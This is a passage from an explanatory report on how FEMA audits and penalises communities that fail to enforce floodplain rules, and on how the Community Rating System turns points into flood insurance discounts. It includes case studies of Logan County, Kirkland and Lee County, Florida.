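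Ten state employees and two from FEMA's regional offices tested the tools in only 15 communities across seven states. They made about 450 comments, mostly on the wording of questions, and FEMA adopted nearly all of them. This was a reasonable way to check whether auditors could use the spreadsheet. To learn whether a high score means a community enforces its rules, FEMA would have to send inspectors to some of the communities that passed a telephone audit.

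Advice now comes in a separate phase after the audit, so that the score reflects the community's condition before anyone helps to improve it. This phase can last up to five years. If problems remain after five years, the community is due for a new audit, and the next auditor can take over the unresolved violations. FEMA expects that some communities will have hundreds of them. In 2023, it said its plans for the enforcement phase were still at an early stage.

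GAO has marked all four recommendations from its 2020 audit as implemented. It closed two of them, on collecting substantial damage data and on sharing information, based on documents from June 2023 that set out FEMA's new procedures. It closed the recommendation to consider alternatives to visits after seeing the new audit guidance in April 2024, and closed the recommendation on unreliable records after FEMA finished modernising its database in September 2024. FEMA told GAO that, with the new database, communities would move towards probation or suspension instead of having their records left open for years. That is hard to reconcile with a follow-up phase of up to five years, unless regional offices choose to act much sooner. GAO closed the recommendations on the evidence of guidance, tools and screenshots, which show that FEMA has built a better system but don't show whether communities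 enforce their rules better.

FEMA planned to switch to the new audits on 1 July 2025, while finishing any visits already in progress under the old process. A year later, at least one state was still using the old name and format. The Nebraska Floodplain Management Division's *2026 July Newsletter* (2026) described community assistance visits that included a driving tour of new developments and a meeting afterwards. A city elsewhere reported in its *2025 CRS Hazard Mitigation Plan Progress Report* (2025) that staff were still dealing with items from a 2023 visit, including a review of the city's permits.

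The states will now carry out the audits with FEMA's new tool, according to the Association of State Floodplain Managers' article *New FEMA NOFOs Bring CAP Changes, CTP Funding Cuts*. FEMA offered them $15 million in support for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as the year before, and barred them from spending it on professional certifications for their staff. That is about $660 for each participating community, and it has to pay for more than audits. To raise coverage from 34% to 60%, auditors would have to check about 2,700 communities a year, up from roughly 1,500. FEMA has estimated even more, 4,000 audits a year at 12 hours each. In that time, most audits would have to end at the telephone call or a review of a few documents.

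## Probation and suspension of communities that do not enforce

When an audit finds houses with their floors too low, FEMA can penalise the community mainly under 44 CFR 59.24, a federal regulation. Under this regulation, a community that has not adopted adequate floodplain rules loses its eligibility for federal flood insurance on a fixed date, but one that has adopted the rules and does not enforce them loses it only if FEMA officials choose to act at several separate stages.

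### Missing rules

Under the 1968 Act, FEMA must suspend a community that misses the six-month deadline for updating its rules to match new flood data, with no probation stage first. FEMA called this suspension "non-discretionary" in a May 2021 amendment to the Code of Federal Regulations that listed four communities in Manistee County, Michigan. FEMA must also suspend, after 30 days' notice, a community that repeals its rules or weakens them below the federal minimum.

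Large cities face the same deadline as villages. FEMA's *National Flood Insurance Program Communities Eligible for Suspension* (2024) lists Tulsa, Oklahoma's second-largest city, among the places due to lose their eligibility on 12 September 2024 unless they acted first. A community can avoid suspension with a single vote. Commissioners in Lake County, South Dakota, approved a new flood ordinance one day before their deadline, according to the local news report *County Commission Avoids FEMA Suspension*.

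A community that misses the date can return to the program by sending FEMA adequate rules. If it allowed anyone to make the flood hazard worse in the meantime, FEMA can require it to first undo as much of the harm as possible. Anyone who built there during the suspension pays a premium based on the building's full risk, according to FEMA.

### Poor enforcement

The process for handling poor enforcement has many more steps. The code sets the main ones, and FEMA's *Community Compliance Program Guidance* (2016) adds a timetable for the agency's staff.

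| Stage | Timing | What FEMA does |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | At least 90 days before probation | Sends the community a list of its violations and tells every policyholder about the coming surcharge |
| Publicity | At least 60 days before probation | Issues a press release explaining the reasons |
| Probation | One year, which FEMA can extend | Adds $50 to every flood policy sold or renewed there |
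| Review | About six months into probation | Decides whether to move towards suspension |
| Show cause | 30 days | Lets the community argue against suspension |
| Final notice | 30 days | Announces the suspension date |
| Suspension | Until FEMA accepts the community's remedies | Stops all sales and renewals |

A community could go from the first warning to suspension in about 11 months if nothing delayed the process. Even reaching probation usually takes far longer, because FEMA starts the process only after advice has failed. For example, FEMA found deficiencies in Bowers Beach, Delaware, in 2010 and announced the town's probation in August 2013 (Insurance Journal, 2013).

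Before suspending a community, FEMA must also send its regional staff to visit, even if the state has already documented the problems. Normally, there must be several problems and they must be "substantive", meaning that they could increase flood damage. FEMA considers mitigating factors, such as a lack of professional staff, newly elected officials or a clean record. A single violation can be enough if it is very serious, such as an obstruction in the floodway that raises flood levels among existing buildings. FEMA can also suspend a community that refuses to meet its staff or ignores its letters.

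Suppose one town has careful building inspectors, but its council adopts the new map a week late. FEMA must suspend the town for that week. A second town adopts the map on time and then lets builders put floors three feet below the base flood elevation. FEMA may spend years advising this town, although its houses are the ones that will flood. The treatment differs because FEMA can tell whether an ordinance is adequate by reading it, but to prove poor enforcement it must build a case from permits, certificates and individual buildings.

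To rejoin the program after being suspended for poor enforcement, a community must formally reaffirm that it will enforce the rules and show what it has fixed. It must also describe any development it has allowed in the hazard area since the suspension. FEMA can make the community wait up to a year after a satisfactory application, or readmit it on probation.

### The $50 surcharge

The surcharge was $25 until October 1992 and has been $50 since, although consumer prices have more than doubled. It adds about 4.5% to a typical premium of $1,100. According to FEMA's *Surcharge (Insurance)*, it runs for a full year even if the community complies sooner. If the community is still on probation one day into the second year, the surcharge applies for all of that year too.

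Policyholders, including those whose houses meet every rule, pay the surcharge through their premiums. Neither the town nor the officials who approved the low floors pay it, so those officials have reason to care only if voters blame them. FEMA makes this more likely by writing to tell every policyholder that the community has failed to enforce its floodplain rules.

FEMA can also sue a community whose acts or failures contributed to flood damage, to recover what the flood programme paid in claims for that damage. But it can do this only after a flood, and its lawyers must first decide that the case is legally sound and fits their priorities.

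### Denying insurance to one building

Section 1316 of the 1968 Act lets FEMA refuse insurance to a single building instead of a whole community. For example, the new house by the river has its floor at 103 feet, one foot below the base flood elevation of 104. The local official cites the owner for the violation and tries to get it fixed. If the owner refuses or there is no practical fix, the community can send FEMA a formal declaration. FEMA then denies federal flood insurance for that house, while the neighbours keep their policies.

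This penalty is much better targeted, but FEMA can impose it only when the state or local government asks, and the local government may be the one that allowed the violation. In Logan County, Colorado, for example, a family had built a house with a basement below the flood level under a variance that the county should have refused. According to minutes from Logan County (2021), the county's floodplain administrator said that the basement would remain. FEMA officials told him that they would not support a denial of insurance until the county had tried other remedies, such as an agreement to use the basement only for storage. The family had followed the county's process, and a denial would have left them without federal flood insurance because of the county's mistake.

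### How often FEMA penalises communities

By November 2019, five decades into the programme, FEMA had put only 77 communities on probation and suspended 12 for failing to enforce the rules, according to The New York Times' *Cities Widely Ignore Federal Flood Protection Rules, With Few Penalties*. Those are about 0.3% and 0.05% of participating communities. Yet more than 2,000 counties had buildings that appeared in FEMA's data to violate the rules.

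Very few communities are on probation at any one time. FEMA's *Notices of Suspended Eligibility* listed five in September 2024: Canyon County in Idaho, Kirkland in Illinois, Belt in Montana, Moffett in Oklahoma and Island County in Washington. FEMA's *National Flood Insurance Community Status and Public Notification* shows six by June 2025, after the agency added Fort Myers Beach in Lee County, Florida. That is about one in every 3,800 participating communities. Logan County was the only community on the list suspended for poor enforcement.

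FEMA issues a separate notice for each map date, listing the communities it will suspend for missing rules. The Michigan notice listed four communities, and the September 2024 notice listed at least eight in Oklahoma, Kansas and Colorado. For those two dates, FEMA scheduled at least as many suspensions for missing rules as it had carried out for poor enforcement in 50 years. Some of these communities probably adopted their rules in time, so fewer may have lost eligibility.

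The program never removes a community because of high claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to National Flood Insurance Program*. A town can flood repeatedly and cost the federal fund a great deal, yet remain in good standing as long as it meets its floodplain management obligations.

### Whether the penalty makes enforcement worthwhile

Suppose a town council considers only the cost of enforcement and the penalty for failing to enforce. Enforcement pays if

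C < p × q × S

where C is the yearly cost of enforcing the rules, p is the chance that FEMA detects poor enforcement in a given year, q is the chance that it imposes a penalty once it has detected it, and S is the size of the penalty.

In a town with 10,000 flood policies, a $50 surcharge comes to $500,000 a year. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.05, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.05 × $500,000, or $5,000 a year. If enforcement requires one more building inspector at, say, $70,000 a year, the council saves a net $65,000 a year by not hiring one.

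| Change | p | q | S | Expected penalty per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.05 | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| Twice as many audits | 0.4 | 0.05 | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Surcharge of $200 | 0.2 | 0.05 | $2 million | $20,000 |
| A penalty for half of detected failures | 0.2 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| A penalty for every detected failure | 0.2 | 1 | $500,000 | $100,000 |

Only the last change would cover the cost of the inspector. Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the expected penalty, but q has the most room to grow. FEMA could raise q by penalizing more of the failures it already knows about, whereas more audits would take staff time.

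The real values of p and q are probably lower than in this example. A p of 0.2 would mean that FEMA audited every community once every five years and never missed a problem. The New York Times reported that FEMA audited 610 communities in 2019, fewer than 3%, down from about 1,500 a year in the early 1990s. With p at 0.03, the expected penalty falls to $750. As for q, FEMA has carried out hundreds of audits a year but has averaged only one or two new probations a year since the programme began. Many audits find nothing serious, but q would reach 5% only if very few audits each year found serious problems.

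Besides paying the surcharge, a community on probation risks suspension. If the 12 suspended communities all went through probation first, about 16% of communities on probation were later suspended. Suppose suspension would reduce the value of each of the town's 10,000 insured properties by $5,000, or $50 million in total. The expected loss from suspension would then be 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.16 × $50 million, or about $80,000 a year, which is enough to justify the inspector. So the threat of suspension could matter far more than the surcharge if local officials believe FEMA would suspend a town of that size.

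### Logan County and Kirkland

Logan County, the one community on FEMA's list of suspensions, had 30 flood policies when FEMA announced its probation, according to FEMA's *Unincorporated Logan County Facing Probation from the National Flood Insurance Program*. The probation surcharge would have raised $1,500 a year across the county, while an engineer's estimate of the base flood elevation for one property cost between $1,500 and $2,000.

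FEMA and state officials visited the county in June 2017. In February 2021, 12 buildings were still in dispute, and FEMA lacked the information to judge ten of them. Some of the elevation certificates the county sent left out the base flood elevation, which FEMA's map of the area did not provide. Some owners would not let anyone onto their land. The floodplain administrator complained that FEMA had not answered his emails for more than a year, and a FEMA official agreed that communication had been poor on both sides.

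FEMA gave the county six more months to produce a plan for each property. That autumn, the commissioners refused to take owners to court. One said the owners had followed all the county's instructions, and the floodplain administrator expected the county to lose, according to the Journal-Advocate's *FEMA raises specter of court* (2021). Probation began on 30 March 2022. Minutes from Logan County (2022) show that a week later, one commissioner asked about private flood insurance in case the county left the programme, and another worried about losing federal money.

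FEMA suspended the county on 30 March 2023, nearly six years after the visit. Five months later, the commissioners declined to sign an agreement with FEMA on new flood mapping, according to Logan County (2023), and their chairman noted that the county was no longer in the programme. The county was still suspended in June 2025. Builders there must still follow Colorado's own building standards for floodplains, but FEMA has given up most of its influence over whether the county enforces them.

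Probation worked better in Kirkland, Illinois. In the 1990s, a landowner filled in marshland and built houses on it despite warnings from FEMA and the state. FEMA spent more than 20 years telling the village to fix the problem before putting it on probation in 2016. The village then began making the changes FEMA wanted and spent $600,000 restoring the wetlands. It was still on probation in June 2025, even though under FEMA's guidance, staff should consider suspension instead of repeatedly extending probation. Moffett was also still on probation then. FEMA had warned the town in 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *Oklahoma Town Facing Probation From National Flood Insurance Program* (2022).

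The threat of probation is sometimes enough to make a community comply. FEMA threatened more than 400 homeowners in Union County, South Dakota, with the surcharge because of poor records and uncontrolled development, and the county submitted the documents FEMA wanted by the deadline, according to Insurance Journal's *Homeowners in a South Dakota County Won’t See Flood Insurance Surcharge* (2015). Telluride, a Colorado ski town with 396 policies, faced probation from March 2024, according to FEMA's *Telluride Facing Probation from the National Flood Insurance Program* (2024). It was not on the list of communities on probation that September, so it probably satisfied FEMA in time. The surcharge would have cost its policyholders less than $20,000 a year in total, so if the warning changed the town's behaviour, embarrassment or fear of suspension was probably a stronger motive than the money.

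### The argument over cooperation

FEMA officials told GAO that they would rather work with communities to fix problems and treat probation and suspension as a last resort. In its 2016 guidance, FEMA argued that most deficiencies arise because local officials don't know or fully understand the rules, or lack the technical skill to apply them. A surcharge solves neither problem. In Poquoson, Virginia, FEMA's data showed 469 homes below the required height, about a tenth of the city's homes, but the floodplain manager told the New York Times that FEMA had never raised the matter with him. It would be unfair to penalise a city for violations that nobody had pointed out, but FEMA and the city can't work together to fix them until FEMA gets in touch.

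Suspension also does the most harm to people who have done nothing wrong. Roy Wright, who ran the flood programme until 2018, said that nobody is in a hurry to take insurance away from an entire community "if only 1% of them are bad actors". In a suspended community, owners could not sell to buyers who needed federally backed mortgages, and after the next flood, more households would have no insurance money for repairs. FEMA would find it harder to help the community recover, which is also its job. Wright added that members of Congress would ask hard questions. They learn of a case early, because FEMA notifies a community's congressional delegation when it sends the first probation letter.

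Livingston Parish, Louisiana, shows how hard it can be to decide whether to suspend a community. After a flood in 2016 left more than 80% of the parish under water, owners rebuilt more than 3,000 badly damaged homes at their old heights, according to FEMA. The parish president, Layton Ricks, said his goal had been to get people back into their homes. Suspension would have taken federal insurance away from flood victims across the parish. When the New York Times reported on the case, FEMA had gone no further than the $50 surcharge and was asking for a plan to raise each house, but the owners had not yet raised them.

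When a community does not enforce its floodplain rules, FEMA can impose a surcharge too small to change much or a suspension so harmful that the agency hesitates to use it. Losing Community Rating System premium discounts falls between these in severity, but this penalty only applies to communities that have earned a discount.

Rachel Sears, who directed FEMA's floodplain management division, argued that violations already carry a penalty, because owners of buildings set too low pay higher premiums. Higher premiums give owners a reason to care about floor heights but do little to influence the officials who issue permits. They also have no effect on owners without federal insurance, and many insured owners still pay less than their risk warrants.

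Rob Moore, a policy analyst at the Natural Resources Defense Council, said there are "no negative consequences for violating the rules". Kirkland and Logan County are exceptions, but Moore is close to right about the typical community with violations. FEMA's preference for advice would be easier to defend if the agency set a deadline for advice to work. FEMA advised Kirkland for more than 20 years, and the village began its repairs only after probation started.

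Chad Berginnis, who heads the Association of State Floodplain Managers, warned that other towns notice when FEMA lets a community off. In a similar case in April 2022, a visitor to the Logan County commissioners' meeting said that the nearby cities of Sterling and Fort Morgan applied the 50% rule to a building's floor area instead of its value, which made it easier for owners to renovate. The county's floodplain administrator replied that Sterling had not been audited and so did not have to prove anything.

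## How the Community Rating System turns points into premium discounts

Under the Community Rating System, communities earn points for floodplain work beyond the required minimum. FEMA uses a community's points to assign it a class, which sets its residents' premium discount.

According to GAO, the scheme aims to reduce flood damage to insurable buildings, to support the insurance programme (partly by making residents aware enough of their risk to buy policies), and to encourage floodplain management that does not push water onto other properties. The second aim explains why a community can earn points for leaflets and websites as well as for higher floors.

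### Joining

An applicant must already comply fully with the minimum rules, and it names a coordinator to gather the evidence and deal with the reviewers. The city of Katy, Texas, was partway through this process in September 2026, according to Covering Katy's *Katy's flood-prevention work could eventually lower residents' flood insurance premiums*. To meet the entry criteria, its council had just amended the flood ordinance to make clear that the city's height requirement also covered equipment such as air-conditioning units. Reviewers were due two days later. If they found faults in the application, Katy would have 30 days to correct them. The city hoped for a decision by spring 2027.

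Membership has grown only slightly since June 2017, when about 5% of participating communities belonged. Most policies are still in member communities, partly because a community's total savings grow with its number of policies. Each step up in class takes another 5% off premiums, or about $55 a year on a typical premium of $1,100. WTKR's *Virginia Beach earns higher FEMA rating, boosting flood insurance discount* reports that the city, which has nearly 20,000 policies, moved from Class 7 to Class 6 on 1 October 2026. At $55 per policy, that step would save its policyholders about $1.1 million a year. The same step would have saved the 30 policyholders in Logan County, Colorado, a total of $1,650 a year, which would not pay for many hours of a coordinator's time.

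### What earns points

Communities can earn credit for 19 activities, which FEMA sorts into four groups and divides into 104 elements. The score for St. Augustine, Florida, shows how the points add up. Mulik, who manages the rating system at FEMA, sent the city its results with a report by the contractor that had checked them (Mulik 2025).

| Group | Examples | Points in 2019 | Points in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
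| Public information | Keeping elevation certificates, answering questions about maps, outreach | 436 | 439 |
| Mapping and regulations | Keeping land open, stricter building rules, controls on stormwater | 1,944 | 2,018 |
| Flood damage reduction | Planning, clearing drains, buying out or protecting existing buildings | 370 | 479 |
| Warning and response | Flood warnings, levee and dam safety | 275 | 285 |
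| Total | | 3,025 | 3,221 |

In 2025, the city earned 1,225 points, or 38% of the total, for keeping flood-prone land free of buildings by owning or regulating it. It earned 422 points for stormwater controls, 224 for stricter building rules and 200 for outreach projects. It also earned 90 points for telling people what the flood maps show, the most any community can get for that activity. It earned 34 points for protecting existing buildings from floods and three for buying them out or moving them.

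Open land prevents future losses because it has no buildings to flood. It does little to protect the roughly 4,560 buildings already in St. Augustine's special flood hazard area. A community with plenty of marsh or parkland can therefore reach a good class while many of its older houses remain as exposed as before.

FEMA multiplies a community's points for mapping and regulations by a factor based on growth in the surrounding county, presumably because rules for new buildings matter more where there is more construction. St. Augustine's factor rose from 1.25 in 2019 to 1.31 in 2025. Without any multiplier, the city would have had 2,743 points in 2025 and would have been one class worse.

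Communities also receive credit for work they did before joining. FEMA (2023) tells prospective members in a brochure, "You're probably already doing many of these activities." Philadelphia's credits included its hazard mitigation plan and community outreach, according to WHYY's *Philadelphians will see 15% discount on flood insurance starting in April*. A discount for existing work may stop a later council from cutting that work, but it does not make anyone safer when the discount begins.

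### From points to a class

If a community has P points and meets the other requirements for its class, the rule is

class = 10 − ⌊P / 500⌋, but never below 1

discount = 5% × (10 − class)

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, so ⌊P / 500⌋ is the number of complete 500-point blocks. A community with 2,650 points has five complete blocks, which puts it in Class 5 with a 25% discount.

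| Points | Complete blocks of 500 | Class | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0 | 10 | None |
| 2,650 | 5 | 5 | 25% |
| 2,750 | 5 | 5 | 25% |
| 2,950 | 5 | 5 | 25% |
| 3,050 | 6 | 4 | 30% |
| 4,500 | 9 | 1 | 45% |
| 5,500 | 11 | 1 | 45% |

Suppose two towns each complete a drainage project worth 100 points. The town that starts at 2,650 gets no extra discount, while the town that starts at 2,950 moves up a class and can show its residents a saving, even though the projects may protect the same number of houses. A council just below a threshold therefore has a strong reason to look for the cheapest 50 points available, but one in the middle of a class has little reason to do anything unless it plans to reach the next threshold.

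A smoother scale, such as 1% for every 100 points, would remove most of this problem. The steps are easier to administer, though, because a dispute over a few points usually doesn't change the discount. In 2025 St. Augustine lost 43 points of credit for advising property owners because it had not publicised the service enough, but it was still 221 points above the threshold for Class 4. Had it started with 3,010 points, the same loss would have reduced the discount for every policyholder in the city.

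### Requirements that points cannot replace

However many points a community has, it must also meet prerequisites for each of the better classes. To reach Class 9, the lowest class with a discount, it needs written procedures for collecting and correcting elevation certificates. It must also meet requirements that depend on its number of repetitive loss properties, FEMA's term for buildings with several flood claims. A community with one to 49 of these properties must map the areas where they stand and write to the owners every year. With 50 or more, it must also adopt a floodplain management plan or study those areas in detail.

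FEMA's *Community Rating System Addendum to the Coordinator's Manual* (2021) says that a community in Class 8 or better must require new houses in the hazard area to stand at least one foot above the base flood elevation. This extra height is called freeboard. The new house by the river would need its floor at 105 feet instead of 104. The added foot equals the rise in flood level that the minimum rules allow from building elsewhere in the floodplain.

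The best classes have stricter prerequisites. Forerunner's *200 Procedures*, a vendor's guide for local officials, lists those for one of the classes better than Class 4. The community must have protected at least a quarter of the buildings on its repetitive loss list, adopted a plan covering several kinds of hazard, and earned at least 150 points for preserving the natural functions of its floodplain. The repetitive loss rule matters most for claims, because without it a community could score highly for open land and neglect its old buildings.

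St. Augustine's history suggests that prerequisites do keep communities out of classes they have the points for. In 2019 the city had 3,025 points, enough for Class 4, but it stayed in Class 5 until the new review. The most likely explanation is that it lacked a prerequisite. By 2025 it had gained 145 points, before the growth multiplier, for a watershed master plan, which guides development across a whole drainage basin. The contractor confirmed that the city met every prerequisite for Class 4.

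FEMA issued a new Coordinator's Manual, the rulebook for the system, in 2025. It merges the 2017 edition with two later supplements and makes few changes to the scoring. According to the Louisiana Department of Transportation & Development's *Louisiana Floodplain Management Factsheet* (2026), the main changes concern sea level rise. To comply with executive orders, FEMA dropped both the requirement that Class 1 communities manage it and several bonus credits for considering it. No community lost credit. FEMA renamed but kept one safeguard, which requires a coastal community that wants credit for a watershed plan to test its drains against a 100-year storm with the water at their outlets at least three feet above mean sea level.

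### How FEMA verifies the score

FEMA pays a private contractor to check the points that communities claim. From 1990 to 2026 the contractor was the Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. Its representative met St. Augustine's officials on 29 April 2025, and the company reported on 25 July. FEMA, which makes the final decision, wrote to the city on 13 August. The new discount did not begin until 1 April 2026 because FEMA changes classes in its insurance manual only twice a year.

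Reviewers return every five years, or every three for some communities with better classes. Mulik told St. Augustine that it was on a three-year cycle, although the classification in the contractor's report was for the next five years. The city's previous verification was in 2019, so the actual gap was six years.

Between reviews, the community recertifies every year. St. Augustine has to send:

- a list of building permits, with the construction certificates
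- records of its publicity and of the advice it gave
- any changes to its floodplain or stormwater ordinances that affect its credit
- copies of its annual letters to residents and to areas that flood repeatedly
- a progress report on its floodplain plan
- an inspection and maintenance report for an open drainage channel
- a review of its annual flood exercise, or of a real flood.

A community's class renews automatically if its documents are in order and FEMA has taken no action against it for breaking the minimum rules. If the community stops doing the work, FEMA can move it to a worse class, a change FEMA calls a retrograde.

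Much of the evidence in the contractor's review, which FEMA calls a field verification, consists of documents. The reviewer takes floor heights from elevation certificates, judges drain clearance partly from the city's own inspection records, and assesses open land from maps and parcel lists. This checking can be rigorous. In 2025 the contractor found that St. Augustine's earlier inventory had counted some land twice, and cut the city's credit by 199 points before the growth multiplier. But the review is much less likely to reveal a house built without a permit, because that house has no certificate in the file. FEMA relies on separate compliance audits to find such buildings.

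After a disaster, the contractor may also postpone a visit or an annual recertification (FEMA, 2024). FEMA adjusts the community's points at the next recertification or visit, though the community must meet its prerequisites throughout. This helps officials who have hundreds of damaged houses to assess, but it also lets the discount continue through the months when enforcement is hardest. In April and May 2024 the contractor's services stopped for about six weeks, and FEMA promised not to penalise communities for deadlines they missed in that time.

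### Who pays for the discounts

FEMA funds the discounts by raising everyone's premium before discounts are applied, not from a separate budget. It sets premiums so that the flood programme collects the same total as it would without the discounts.

Suppose member communities account for a share s of all premiums before discounts, and their average discount is d. If FEMA multiplies every premium by k and then applies the discounts, it collects k × (1 − s × d) of the original total. To collect the full amount it needs

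k = 1 / (1 − s × d)

With 70% of premiums in member communities and an average discount of 15%, s × d is 0.105 and k is about 1.12. The table shows the effect on a policy that would cost $1,000 without the rating system.

| Community | Discount | Premium with the rating system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a member | None | $1,117 | +12% |
| Class 9 | 5% | $1,061 | +6% |
| Class 8 | 10% | $1,006 | +1% |
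| Class 7 | 15% | $950 | −5% |
| Class 5 | 25% | $838 | −16% |
| Class 1 | 45% | $615 | −39% |

Residents save money only if their own discount is larger than s × d, the average discount across the programme, which is 10.5% here. Residents of a Class 9 community get a 5% discount, so they pay more than they would if nobody had a discount.

Philadelphia joined in April 2026 with a 15% discount. The city expects savings of about $424,000 a year, or roughly $118 for each of the approximately 3,600 properties insured in 2024. That is the right figure for a council deciding whether to join, because policyholders pay the higher base premium either way. Compared with having no rating system, the gain would be only about $35 per property, using the same illustrative factor of 1.12.

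Discounts alone therefore cannot make flood insurance cheaper for everyone. If all communities reached Class 5, FEMA would have to raise base premiums by a third, and everybody would pay the same as before. Policyholders as a group benefit only if the credited work reduces claims.

Brent, Ren and Wrenn (2024), in *The distributional impact of FEMA's community rating system*, measured the transfers using FEMA's records of individual policies from 2009 to 2019. They calculated what each household's premium would have been without the discount and the general increase that funded it, then compared that with the actual premium. About 68% of policies were in member communities, yet more than 65% of all policyholders paid more than they would have without the scheme. So for some members the increase must have exceeded the discount, as one would expect from the Class 9 example.

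The transfers were small. For 90% of policyholders, the yearly effect ranged from a saving of $146 to an extra cost of $105, or no more than 0.2% of the median household income in participating communities. For 95%, it ranged from a saving of $214 to an extra cost of $156. Large discounts drive the transfers, but fewer than 1% of policies had a discount above 25%.

Flood risk predicted who gained twice as strongly as any other characteristic the researchers measured. Premiums tended to fall in riskier, more populous, urban and better-educated communities, while rural and higher-income communities tended to pay more. The rating system therefore makes it slightly cheaper to live where floods are more likely, although Brent and colleagues doubt that such small differences affect where people choose to live.

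Taxpayers fund some of the work that earns discounts, because communities can use federal mitigation grants to buy out houses or improve drains and then collect points for it. Receiving such a grant was associated with 68 more points and an extra discount of 0.55%. This is roughly consistent with FEMA's scale, on which 68 points are worth an average of 0.68%. The grants may not have caused the whole increase, because an office that is good at winning grants is probably also good at documenting points.

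### The discount under Risk Rating 2.0

The study's data end before FEMA began to price each property individually under Risk Rating 2.0. GAO reported in 2020 that the discount of 5% per class applied to properties in the special flood hazard area. FEMA now applies the same percentage in every flood zone, including outside that area. If the discounts remain revenue-neutral, extending them to more policies raises base premiums further.

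According to WTKR, the discount applies to policies charged the full premium for their risk. Many owners do not yet pay that premium, so some may save less from a new discount than their city's announcement suggests.

Individual pricing also makes a community-wide percentage discount harder to justify. Suppose a Class 5 town has a raised house with a premium of $600 and an older, lower house next door with a premium of $2,400. The 25% discount saves the first owner $150 and the second $600. The house more likely to flood gets the bigger saving, even if nothing the town did has made it safer. An extra foot of elevation may also lower the raised house's premium twice, once directly and once through the points the town earned for requiring it. A percentage discount would match risk only if the town's work cut expected losses by the same proportion for both houses. That is plausible for a flood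 warning or a cleared drain, but much less so for a building rule that applies only to new houses.

### An interruption and an unfinished redesign

FEMA has been working on a replacement for the Community Rating System since 2022. It invited public comments in 2021 and sought more through its *Request for Information on the National Flood Insurance Program's Community Rating System* (2024). It also drew on a 2023 GAO report, which concluded that Risk Rating 2.0 had made premiums sounder but that the flood insurance programme needed broader reform. FEMA said it was considering small improvements and "bold shifts". Tony Hake, a FEMA official, told insurance regulators that the agency would plan the new system in 2025 and introduce it in 2026, according to Shashoua's *FEMA updating flood rating system*.

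The Community Rating System's work was interrupted in 2026 after FEMA cancelled the contract in March. The Association of State Floodplain Managers' *NFIP Code Blue* reported that recertifications, visits, upgrades and new applications were on hold. Lake County, Florida, was about to move from a 15% to a 20% discount when the work stopped. Its commissioners voted on 14 April to ask members of Congress for help, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Lake County appeals to lawmakers regarding flood insurance premium discounts*.

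A FEMA spokeswoman said the agency had no plans to end the rating system and accused Verisk of falsely telling towns that it lacked the resources to operate, the Ledger-Transcript reported. FEMA may well have intended to keep the system, but Lake County's stalled upgrade suggests that some reviews had stopped.

The reviews had resumed by the autumn, at least in places. Katy was expecting its reviewers in September. In November, Treasure Island, Florida, moved from Class 6 to Class 5 after completing its verification, according to Tampa Bay Beacons' *Around town* (2026). Its residents should receive an extra 5% off their premiums in April or October 2027. Virginia Beach's promotion on 1 October is weaker evidence that reviews had resumed, because FEMA may have processed it before the contract ended. It is unclear who now carries out the reviews.

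The new system had not replaced the old one by then, and Treasure Island's discount still rose by one 5% step, as under the old rules. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed reforming the rating system among the proposals of the presidential council reviewing FEMA. The council wanted the reform to promote local responsibility for reducing flood risk and to align floodplain standards with updated maps.

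## Lee County, Florida: the attempt to remove flood discounts in 2024

FEMA can withdraw a community's premium discount if it finds that the community does not enforce the minimum rules. In March 2024 it told five neighbouring communities on Florida's Gulf coast that they would lose their discounts because of how they had overseen rebuilding after Hurricane Ian. The five were Cape Coral, Bonita Springs, Estero, Fort Myers Beach and Lee County, whose government regulates building only in the unincorporated area outside its cities and towns. Fort Myers Beach lost its discount for a year, and the other four kept theirs.

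### Rebuilding after Ian

Hurricane Ian struck on 28 September 2022. Lee County, defending its record to FEMA in June 2024, said it had more than 65,000 buildings in its special flood hazard area. After the storm, it had 15 code enforcement officers to send into the field and found about 45 more people elsewhere. By 12 October 2022, its teams, surveying from the road, had recorded 24,585 damaged homes.

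Inspectors could see a missing roof from the road but not a soaked wall, so the county waited to do the 50% calculation until an owner applied for a repair permit. The county said FEMA's guidance allowed this. *FEMA stuns Florida with pricey hurricane penalty* (Frank, 2024) pointed out that this method produced no damage assessment for anyone who rebuilt without a permit. County staff drove around looking for unpermitted work, and by June 2024 the county had opened more than 5,800 cases of suspected violations.

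Owners who did apply could estimate their repairs at a standard cost per square foot. After Ian, the county set the rate at $30 for houses with up to 18 inches of water, half what it had used since 2015. The table applies the county's rates to a house with 1,500 square feet to repair and a building value of $150,000.

| Rate per square foot | When the county used it | Repair estimate | Share of value | Result |
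|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | After Ian, for shallow flooding | $45,000 | 30% | Restore as it was |
| $60 | From 2015, and after Ian for deeper flooding | $90,000 | 60% | Raise the house |
| $85 | From January 2024 | $127,500 | 85% | Raise the house |

Shallow flooding costs less to repair than deep flooding. The county said it had based the $30 per square foot on the judgement of three licensed contractors on its staff and on data from a restoration company, and it preferred owners to submit itemised estimates instead. But at that rate, a house that needed repairs across its whole floor area would reach the 50% threshold only if the building was worth $60 per square foot or less. Most ordinary houses were worth more than that, so they would have stayed below the threshold.

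New flood maps also took effect on 17 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the storm. They raised the base flood elevation by two feet or more for over 17,000 buildings. As a result, many owners who crossed the 50% threshold after that date had to build higher than they would have under the old maps.

### The warnings of 2023

In February 2023 Lee County kept its Class 5 rating and 25% discount after a regular verification by FEMA, according to the county's *Post-Hurricane Ian Compliance Response to FEMA*. In a letter of 15 February, FEMA warned the county that failure to enforce the rules on substantial damage could lead to a retrograde, probation or suspension. In a letter of the same date, FEMA (2023) warned Fort Myers Beach that the town risked its class if it judged damage against inaccurate market values, and advised it not to use the county property appraiser's values.

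County officials could have taken the verification result as reassurance, although a community can pass verification while repairs in its flooded areas go badly. After FEMA staff visited on 7 March 2023 to look at how the county was handling substantial damage, FEMA wrote that the county's Class 5 rating reflected its "dedication to higher standards".

FEMA's next warning, a letter dated 6 December 2023, was more specific. In it, FEMA (2023) asked for nearly 600 building permits by 12 January and said that failure to provide the information "will lead to enforcement action". It added that the first such action against a member of the rating system is a move to Class 10, which carries no discount.

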